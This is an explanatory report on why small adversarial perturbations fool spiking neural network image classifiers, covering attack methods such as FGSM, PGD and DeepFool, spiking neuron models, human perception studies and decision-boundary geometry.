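# Why imperceptible adversarial perturbations can fool spiking neural network classifiers

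## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and spiking neurons

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning classifier's input that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier give the wrong label. For example, a classifier may label a photograph correctly but label the altered copy "ostrich". Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns conventional neural networks, which are layered programs whose units pass continuous values to one another. A spiking neural network is also layered, but at each time step its units either send a pulse, called a spike, or send nothing (1 or 0). The design borrows from nerve cells, and engineers like it mainly because it needs little power. In the tutorial *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021) call the energy benefits uncontroversial but leave open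 whether spikes are any better for the computation itself.

Adversarial perturbations fool spiking networks, even though all-or-nothing pulses seem like they should help against small perturbations. They seem helpful because a change that neither makes a unit fire nor stops it from firing leaves that unit's output unchanged.

### What a classifier returns, and what counts as adversarial

A classifier computes one score for each possible class and returns the class with the highest score as its label. Write x for the input. For an image, x is a list of m brightness values, scaled here to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and

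f(x) = the class j whose score zⱼ(x) is highest.

The inputs at which the predicted class changes, because the two highest scores tie there, form the decision boundary.

Suppose the classifier gets x right, so that f(x) = y, the true class. An adversarial example is a second input x′ = x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ y.

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the maximum allowed size of δ. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label and is at least as hard.

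The double bars stand for a norm, a way of putting a single number on the size of δ. Two norms dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ²)

The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single value, while the L2 norm combines all the changes, as ordinary distance does, so a perturbation can be smaller than another by one norm and larger by the other. For example, images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so m = 3,072. Shifting every value in an image by 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels, produces a perturbation with an L∞ norm of about 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Switching one value from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest unchanged produces a perturbation for which both norms equal 1. This second perturbation is smaller than the first by the L2 norm but about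 32 times as large by the L∞ norm. A perturbation budget therefore has to specify the norm, and both norms only approximate what a person would notice.

### Finding the perturbation

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest L2 change r that makes a network return a chosen wrong label l while every pixel stays in its valid range. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they ran a general-purpose optimiser on a substitute, minimising

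c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

and searching over the constant c until the network returned l. The loss is a number that falls as the scores come to favour the label l. It is there for a practical reason: the label jumps from one class to another, and an optimiser needs a quantity that changes gradually.

The method found a close, hard-to-see adversarial example for every sample they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading image network, they reported an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images. If this is the root-mean-square measure they define for their handwritten-digit experiments, it amounts to fewer than two brightness levels out of 255. The digit experiments also showed that the size of a perturbation does not by itself explain the errors. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, while adversarial changes with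 a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with one formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker wants to raise L(x, y), the loss for the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of m slopes, one for each brightness value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, so every value moves by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative.

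For an input with three values, where the loss has slopes of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.02 and ε = 0.01, FGSM changes the values by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. If the loss followed those slopes exactly, it would rise by 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.0042, and no other change within the same L∞ limit could raise it more. Real losses are not exactly linear, so FGSM is an approximation, but Goodfellow et al. argued that conventional networks are close enough to linear for it to work.

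Their best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet, another image network. That is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion to real numbers. An 8-bit image has already discarded everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so they argued that a classifier has no rational reason to react to changes smaller than that. Other perturbations in the same paper are much larger. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25 and drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%. They justified this size by arguing that the digits are essentially black and white and that people can still read them after such a change. In a photograph, a shift of a quarter of the brightness range would be visible.

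A single step can overshoot or go the wrong way once the slopes change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slopes afresh at each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is a projection, which pulls the result back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Under an L∞ budget the projection is simple: any value that has strayed more than ε from its original goes back to the limit. The attacker also keeps the values between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can run it again from other starting points.

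Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this and similar experiments that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Higher maxima could still exist where gradients do not lead, so a PGD run that finds no adversarial example does not prove that none exists. PGD also needs a usable gradient, which is hard to obtain from a spiking network.

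### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A unit in a conventional network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs a continuous function of the sum. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum when positive and zero otherwise. A spiking neuron computes the same weighted sum but adds it to a running total, the membrane potential, part of which leaks away at each time step. When the potential reaches the firing threshold, the neuron emits a spike and its potential drops.

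The usual version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its ancestry goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that it behaved roughly like a circuit of a resistor and a capacitor. In discrete time the model needs three lines:

V[t] = βU[t−1] + I[t]

the neuron spikes at step t if V[t] ≥ θ

U[t] = V[t] − θ after a spike, and U[t] = V[t] otherwise

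I[t] is the weighted input at step t, and θ is the firing threshold. β is the fraction of the potential that carries over from one step to the next, so nothing leaks when β = 1 and the neuron has no memory of earlier steps when β = 0. V is the potential before any reset, and U is the potential afterwards.

Let β = 0.5 and θ = 1, start the neuron at zero, and feed it a constant input of 0.60 for four steps.

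| Step | Carried over (βU) | Input | Potential V | Spike | Left after reset (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | no | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | no | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 | yes | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.60 | 0.625 | no | 0.625 |

No single input is large enough to make the neuron fire. The total takes three steps to reach the threshold, and the neuron emits one spike in four steps.

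Models differ in how they reset the potential after a spike, which changes the calculated values. The calculation above subtracts the threshold in the same step as the spike, as does *Time to Spike?* (Nguyen, Araya and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical study of these networks. The basic equation in the tutorial by Eshraghian and colleagues subtracts it one step later, after the leak, which makes the potential at step four 0.125 instead of 0.625. The tutorial also gives a variant that scales the subtraction by β, which restores the value of 0.625. Some models reset the potential to zero and discard the excess. In all these versions, the neuron keeps a continuous total and outputs a 0 or 1, but two papers that both use the term "leaky integrate-and-fire" may be using slightly different neuron models.

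### From pixels to spikes, and from spikes to a label

A photograph has no time steps, so a spiking network needs a rule for presenting it over time. Direct encoding feeds the same real-valued pixels to the first layer at every step, without converting them to spikes. Each first-layer neuron therefore receives a constant input, like the neuron in the table, and the first spikes appear at that layer's output.

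Poisson encoding turns each pixel into random spikes whose rate follows its brightness. At every step, a pixel of brightness 0.60 emits a spike with probability 0.60, independently of the other steps. Over four steps it produces 2.4 spikes on average, but a single run can produce anywhere from zero (about 3% of the time) to four (about 13%). Brightening that pixel by 8/255 raises the average only to about 2.5. This randomness matters for attacks because the same image can receive different labels on different runs, whereas a network with direct encoding gives an image the same label every time, provided that nothing else in the network is random.

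Other schemes encode information in the timing of a spike or send spikes only when brightness changes. Eshraghian and colleagues warn that converting ordinary data into spikes almost always reduces accuracy, because the conversion loses information, and they advise against it when it can be avoided.

The network must output one score per class. The simplest way is to give each class an output neuron and count its spikes over all the time steps. The predicted label is the class whose neuron spikes most. If the "cat" neuron fires three times and the "dog" neuron twice, the label is "cat". Because counts are whole numbers, ties occur easily when there are few time steps.

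The other common way is to read the potentials of the output neurons without letting them fire. Each output neuron adds up the weighted spikes from the layer below over time, and the total is its score. Nguyen and colleagues analyse networks of this kind, which use direct encoding at the input and read potentials at the output. A given network can produce only a finite set of scores, because the spikes that feed them are zeros and ones over a limited number of steps, although the scores can be fractional and look continuous.

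### Training through a step function

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds that direction by multiplying the derivatives of every operation between a weight and the loss. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) explains that this fails for spiking neurons because the spike function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The standard remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network uses true spikes in the forward pass, but in the backward pass the training program replaces the spike function's derivative with that of a smooth curve that rises through the threshold. With a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), the neuron above at V = 0.90 gets a derivative of about 0.25 instead of 0, so training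 can adjust a weight based on a spike that nearly happened. Researchers have used many different curves successfully, which suggested to Neftci and colleagues that the exact shape is not crucial for training. An attacker can use the same substitution to compute a gradient with respect to the input pixels for FGSM or PGD, though not necessarily an accurate one.

### Three meanings of "discrete output"

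People who hope spiking will protect a classifier usually point to its discrete output, which can mean a single spike, a spike count or the class label. These three respond differently to a change in the input.

The neuron in the table shows the difference. When its input rises from 0.60 to 0.62, all four potentials change, to 0.62, 0.93, 1.085 and 0.6625, but the output is still one spike at step three. Any constant input from about 0.571 to just below 0.667 gives the same output, so no part of a change within that range reaches the next layer.

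Lower the input to 0.55 instead. The potentials now run 0.55, 0.825, 0.9625 and 1.03, and the neuron fires at step four instead of step three. The individual spikes have changed. The spike count has not, since there is still one. A later layer that responds to timing would receive something new, and a readout that only counts would register no difference. At an input of 0.50 the neuron never fires and the count falls to 0. At 0.67 it fires at steps two and four and the count rises to 2. (These are changes in the neuron's summed input. A budget on the pixels limits them only through the weights.)

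The class label is coarser still. If the "cat" neuron fires four times and the "dog" neuron once, "cat" can lose two spikes without changing the label. A perturbation can therefore rearrange many spikes inside the network, and alter several of the final counts, while the label stays the same.

Every classifier outputs a discrete label, however, whether or not it uses spikes. Szegedy and colleagues defined the conventional networks they attacked as functions from pixel values to a discrete set of labels. A conventional image classifier also returns the same label for many slightly different versions of a photograph, yet adversarial perturbations still fool it. A discrete label therefore gives spiking networks no special protection. If spiking does protect a classifier, the protection must come from the spikes or the counts.

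Eshraghian and colleagues suggest that noise arriving at a neuron may be absorbed into its below-threshold potential and never reach the next neuron, much as a digital signal survives a noisy cable. The idea is reasonable, and the single neuron above does behave that way over part of its range, but they present it as a possibility rather than a measured result.

In *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) attacked whole spiking classifiers in experiments that included MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported an attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs that end up with a wrong label) above 99% on most of their benchmarks. They also concluded that spiking networks resist attack better than conventional ones. Both findings can hold, because a classifier can require a larger perturbation and still be fooled nearly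 every time. But a success rate of 99% is hard to reconcile with the idea that spikes delete small disturbances before they spread.

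## What "imperceptible" means

Papers on adversarial perturbations use "imperceptible" to make three different claims. The strongest is that a person cannot tell the altered image from the original. A weaker claim is that a person may see the change but still gives the image the same label, as when a cat looks grainy but is still recognizable as a cat. The third is only that the change is small in a norm, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with no reference to human perception. This report calls these changes invisible, label-preserving and small, respectively.

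An invisible change preserves the correct label, since someone who cannot tell two images apart has no reason to name them differently. A small change can be visible, and it can also change the correct label. The definition of an adversarial example requires the correct label to stay the same, because the classifier's answer is a mistake only if y is still the right answer for the altered image. It does not require the change to be invisible, although Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that people often think it does. Invisibility matters for security because a person who notices tampering can act on it.

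### Why papers measure a norm

An attack such as PGD has to keep the image within set limits at every step. A computer can check a norm almost instantly, and a shared ε lets different laboratories compare results. Asking a person at every step is much slower, though *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) did build human judgements into the search. It describes norms as the usual proxy for human perception but calls the assumption behind them poorly founded.

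The size of the perturbation budget is a reliable proxy for imperceptibility when the budget is very small. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the perturbation in Goodfellow et al.'s GoogLeNet demonstration is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. At larger budgets, people can notice some perturbations within the budget and miss others that exceed it.

The L∞ norm of a perturbation can be a poor guide to whether people will notice it. Suppose a handwritten "1" is drawn as a white bar, 20 pixels tall and a few pixels wide, on a black background. Shifting the bar one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from black to white and 20 from white to black, so the L∞ norm of the change is 1, the largest possible. Hardly anyone would notice the shift. With a budget of ε = 0.3, a common choice for handwritten digits, an attacker could instead leave the bar in place and cover the background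 with grey patches up to 76 brightness levels above black. Anyone would see these patches, although the digit would remain readable, yet their L∞ norm is less than a third of the shift's.

The same happens with photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measures the changes to two 32 × 32 photographs that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated to fool a classifier. The pictures still looked much like the originals, yet the L∞ norm of each change was at least 0.87 and the L2 norm at least 15.8.

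Sharif et al. then tested whether a perturbation with a small norm guarantees that people still give the image the same label. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial images made to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The study used the L2 and L∞ norms as well as L0, which counts the changed pixels.

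| Images and size of change | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct labels, made to fool the network | Correct labels, made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0: 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column shows what a budget permits, not what attacks normally produce. A member of the team turned each digit into another by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels. Sharif et al. say that earlier adversarial examples may well have been imperceptible, but their test measured labels, not visibility. They concluded from the 89% that an L2 distance of 6 is a reasonable bound. On a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is a root-mean-square change of about 28 brightness levels per value, which is almost certainly visible.

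Even a perturbation within 8/255, the usual budget for colour photographs, can change what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a picture of a house that most human observers called a road after an attack within that budget. The attacked classifier was unusually robust, and fooling it apparently required changes that people would also find meaningful.

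Other distance measures also have problems. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several with people's judgements of when a change becomes just noticeable. None matched, though the 3-norm (which cubes the changes where L2 squares them) came closest. Some researchers now use distances computed from the internal activations of a trained network. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations can reverse those measures' results too, which is unsurprising because they are built from the kind of network that such perturbations fool.

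### What viewers notice at 8/255

The direct way to test invisibility is to ask people to spot the altered images. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, did this with 330 people and photographs of birds. Each person saw examples of clean and perturbed images and then judged 50 more, one at a time. They nearly always missed changes of 1/255, but caught most at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

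Other tests give lower figures. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which used photographs of people, viewers answered correctly 61% of the time at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew that some images were perturbed flagged 27% of them at a budget of 8 levels and 42% at 16.

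At the same ε, most viewers may therefore notice the change or miss it, depending on the attack, the pictures and the task. The bird photographs were also 224 × 224 pixels, so their detection rates may not carry over to the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. An 8/255 perturbation can fairly be described as small, usually label-preserving and sometimes visible.

Studies of spiking networks tend to infer that a change is invisible from its size. *Is Spiking Secure?* (2019) partly accounts for human vision with a formula that treats a change as harder to see where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot. It then sets a maximum distance that the eye supposedly tolerates. Two later papers rely on percentages that don't measure what people saw. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) calls its examples "nearly indistinguishable" from the originals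 because the average perturbation was at most 0.0585%. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar claim about human observers because its attack changed 0.1% of the pixels in recordings of gestures.

*Sneaky Spikes* (2023), a study of spiking networks, did recruit viewers. Twenty-five people looked at sets of four images and tried to pick the one the attacker had altered. The alterations were backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker plants in the training data to control the network later, so the study did not test whether people can see adversarial perturbations. For the spiking attacks above, then, the evidence that the perturbations are small is stronger than the evidence that they are invisible. Even if a careful viewer could spot a small perturbation, we would still need to explain why it changes the label.

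### Do the same perturbations affect people?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed to fool neural networks also mislead humans. They showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The short exposure kept people from scoring perfectly even on clean images, so a small effect could show up in their errors. They computed the perturbations by attacking ten conventional networks at once, each with an added first layer that imitated the eye's blurring away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation budget of 32/255 was large enough to notice, but a person with unlimited time would normally still name the right class.

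To check whether perturbations of that size cause errors simply by making the picture worse, the researchers turned each one upside down before adding it. This kept its size and texture, but it no longer lined up with the image. The upside-down perturbations changed the predictions of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images.

People did worse on the properly aligned perturbations. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, reports this experiment again and puts the increase in errors over the control at 4 to 9 percentage points. Some of the effect may come from the perturbation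 covering up useful parts of the animal. When 50 other people had unlimited time with the cats and dogs, a gap remained, with 13.5% errors against 8.9%.

Their newer experiments used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and no time limit. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In one experiment, the picture showed neither of the classes that the perturbations targeted. For example, one copy of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Since the picture itself gives no reason to prefer either copy, any consistent preference has to come from the perturbations.

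People showed a slight preference for the copy that the perturbation favoured. At 2 levels they chose it on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. People's bias grew with the size of the change, but even at 16 levels they made few mistakes when asked what a picture showed.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* criticises forced-choice tests like these. It reports that earlier agreement between people and networks fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options, and attributes much of the earlier agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour. The omelette experiment addresses part of this objection, because people's choices between the same two copies shifted when the question changed from "more cat-like" to "more truck-like".

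A more serious qualification is that all these perturbations came from networks trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images generated as it trains, produces networks whose perturbations affect people more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used such networks to find low-norm changes that strongly shifted which category people saw, at sizes where random noise has little effect. "Slightly influenced" therefore describes how people respond to attacks designed for ordinary networks, not to all small perturbations.

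### The argument from the brain

Brains compute with spikes, but their apparent resistance to adversarial perturbations is weak evidence that spiking protects a classifier, because it has not been tested as directly as a network's. An attacker with full access to a network can follow its gradient, and nobody can do that with a brain. The human experiments only tested whether perturbations built for artificial networks also fooled people. A spiking network would also look much more robust if attackers could only use perturbations made for other systems.

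Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded spikes from small groups of neurons at 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that carries information about objects. They fitted an artificial network to predict the responses, ran PGD on that network to find perturbations that should change a site's firing the most, and showed the monkey the clean and perturbed images. They then refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days.

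They measured sensitivity as the average change in response to a perturbation of a given size, divided by the normal variation of that response across clean images. The recording sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a conventional network without adversarial training, which fits the usual belief that brains are more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in conventional networks with adversarial training. The monkey's measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of the cortex.

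The sites responded even to perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, which is less than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white. In a separate test, 50 people comparing briefly flashed images detected changes of this size with 51% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Perturbations with an L2 norm of 10 made a site fire about 310 spikes per second on average for pictures from the category it normally responded to least, compared with 216 for the category it normally responded to most.

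The inferior temporal cortex is roughly six processing stages into the brain, so a nearly invisible change passed through several layers of real spiking neurons and still altered firing there. This counts against the idea that spikes absorb small disturbances.

Guo and colleagues measured the monkey's neural responses, not its choices, so their results don't show that it misidentified anything. *A comment on Guo et al* (2022) objects that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, so the recordings don't establish how robust the animal's perception is as a whole. The objection is fair, but the argument for spiking still fails, because if perception is robust while the individual sites are not, the protection must come from the way the brain combines many neurons or from some later correction. Guo and colleagues also consider both possible.

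Brains differ from artificial spiking networks in many other ways that could explain human robustness. Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences between people and the networks that researchers usually attack, and spiking is not among them. People learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have brains full of feedback connections. A standard spiking classifier learns to label a fixed set of still images and passes signals in one direction, so it resembles a conventional network more than a brain in all four respects. Biological neurons also respond with random variation, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding such variation to artificial networks makes them harder to fool.

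The conventional networks with adversarial training matched the robustness of the monkey's recording sites without spikes, so spiking is not necessary for the robustness that Guo et al. measured in the cortex. Spiking is also not enough to keep a classifier from being fooled, since the attacks of Liang et al. usually fooled artificial spiking classifiers.

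## How a small change reaches the decision boundary

The geometry is easiest to see in a classifier with two classes and a single linear score,

g(x) = w·x + b.

Here w is a list of m weights, one for each brightness value, and b is a constant. The product w·x is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ. The classifier outputs "cat" when g(x) is positive and "dog" when it is negative, so its decision boundary is the flat surface where g(x) = 0. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary. A perturbation smaller than the margin cannot change the label, whatever its direction.

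### The margin of a linear classifier

A perturbation δ changes the score from g(x) to g(x) + w·δ. To reach the boundary, an attacker looks for the smallest δ that satisfies w·δ = −g(x).

Take the L2 norm first. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points straight along w, or straight against it, shifts the score most. The shift is then ‖w‖₂ times the length of δ. Setting it equal to |g(x)| gives

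L2 margin = |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂, with δ = −g(x)·w / ‖w‖₂².

Under an L∞ limit of ε, each value contributes most when it moves the full ε in the direction that its weight's sign dictates, and the contributions add up to ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁, so

L∞ margin = |g(x)| / ‖w‖₁, with δ = −(g(x) / ‖w‖₁)·sign(w).

For example, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a score of 0.1, the L2 margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−0.12, −0.16). The L∞ margin is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143, and the corresponding perturbation lowers both inputs by that amount. Either perturbation brings the score to zero, and any further movement in the same direction flips the label. FGSM computes the L∞ solution, so it is exact for a linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out.

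Doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves both margins unchanged, so robustness depends on the score relative to the size of the weights, not on the score alone. The same holds with more than two classes, where each wrong class j has its own boundary with the true class y. For linear scores, the L2 distance to that boundary is the gap between the two scores divided by ‖wⱼ − w_y‖₂. The margin is the smallest of these distances, and the wrong class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score.

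### Chosen directions and random ones

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. Suppose half of their weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. If an attacker moves each value by 8/255 (about 0.0314) in the direction of its weight's sign, each change adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but all 3,072 together add about 0.96.

If the direction of each value is random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. The chosen signs produce a shift √3,072, or about 55, times that standard deviation, because a sum of m equal-sized contributions grows in proportion to m when their signs agree and typically only in proportion to √m when their signs are random. The two perturbations are the same size in both the L∞ and the L2 norm.

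Suppose the image has a score of 0.5. Its L∞ margin is 0.5/30.72, or about 4 brightness levels, so the attacker needs about half of the 8/255 budget. With random signs at the full 8/255, reaching the boundary would take a shift 29 standard deviations from the average, which will not happen in practice. Random signs would typically shift the score by 0.5 only if every value moved by about 230 of the 255 levels, which would destroy most of the picture.

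The same result follows from angles. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) derives that, for a flat boundary, the distance to the boundary along any direction is the L2 margin divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and w. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost at a right angle to w, with a typical cosine of about 1/55, so a perturbation in that direction has to be about 55 times as large as the L2 margin to cross the boundary.

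This explains why random noise did far less harm than much smaller adversarial changes in the digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. Those digits have 784 values, and √784 is 28. It also explains why training on noisy images helps so little. Noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so the training rarely includes the changes that would fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with either +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel, and another on digits with random amounts between −0.25 and 0.25 added. FGSM with ε = 0.25 fooled the first on 86.2% of digits and the second on 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

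### When the boundary curves

The scores of a neural network do not follow one straight line, but near a given input a tangent can stand in for them:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

The gradient ∇g(x) replaces w, and |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂ estimates the L2 margin. The estimate is good if the gradient hardly changes between the input and the boundary. If it does change, an attacker can move the input to the estimated boundary, recompute the gradient there and repeat. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this method.

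If the score for an input (x₁, x₂) is g = x₁² + x₂² − 0.16, the decision boundary is a circle of radius 0.4 around the origin. The starting input (0.8, 0) is 0.4 away from the circle.

| Step | x₁ | Score g | Slope | Move (g / slope) | New x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.0081 | 0.82 | 0.0099 | 0.4001 |

The first tangent underestimates the distance by a quarter, but after three steps the point is just outside the circle. Its label has not changed yet, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by a number slightly above 1 (1.02 in the published experiments) to move the point across. Here, that takes x₁ to about 0.392. With several classes, the method computes a tangent for each other class at every step and moves the point towards the closest estimated boundary.

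Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the average L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations as a percentage of the image's L2 norm. It was 20% for a small network on MNIST, 2.3% for a network on CIFAR-10 and 0.19% for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The corresponding figures for FGSM were 100%, 12% and 4.7%. This comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM minimises the L∞ norm rather than the L2 norm, and the researchers gave FGSM a single ε per network, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool chooses the step that looks best at each iteration, which does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation. But any perturbation that flips the label is at least as large as the distance to the decision boundary, so the average distance is no greater than DeepFool's figures.

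Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary's curvature is small enough, the distance to it in a random direction is still, with high probability, of the order of √m times the margin. A more sharply curved boundary might make random noise more dangerous by bending towards the input in many directions.

They also considered an attacker who is restricted to k randomly chosen directions but can combine them in the most harmful way. The required perturbation is then about √(m/k) times the margin. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about 10 times the margin, which may still be hard to see. In one demonstration, they used only combinations of faint copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. This still changed a photograph's label, and they could not tell the altered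 photograph from the original.

In their measurements on four networks, three of them trained on photographs, the average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the formula's prediction for values of k down to a hundredth of m. These tests don't settle the case of a single random direction, for which the proof requires an even flatter boundary. The researchers supported the assumption of low curvature mainly by plotting two-dimensional slices through the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met.

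In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped the boundary in more directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they looked for the closest boundary point, then the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly. In a conventional network without adversarial training, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction, and the boundary was usually also close in directions between the chosen ones.

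This is evidence against an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might occupy tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. It is consistent with random noise being harmless, because fifty dimensions are fewer than 2% of 3,072, and a random perturbation has very little of its length in them.

### The argument that networks are too linear

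Goodfellow and colleagues gave a four-step argument that networks have adversarial examples because many small contributions add up.

1. If every value changes by less than the precision of the image file, the label should stay the same.
2. A linear score can nevertheless shift by ε·a·m, where a is the average size of a weight. The limit ε does not depend on the number of input values, but the shift grows in proportion to it. With enough values, many negligible changes add up to a large one.
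3. Conventional networks behave almost linearly, because that makes them easier to train. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and designers tune units with smoother curves to stay mostly in their near-linear range.
4. A perturbation computed as if the network were linear should therefore fool it.

The success of FGSM is the main evidence for the last step. As ε varied along the FGSM direction for one digit, the class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. With ε = 0.25, FGSM also fooled a classifier built from radial basis functions, units that respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, on 55.4% of digits. That classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a conventional network attacked in the same way. The argument could also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools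 another, because if networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, the same direction will harm them all.

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear only within each one, so the claim of linearity is false if taken literally. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that the network's output bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. But a function with many slight bends can still rise steadily overall, which is enough for FGSM to work.

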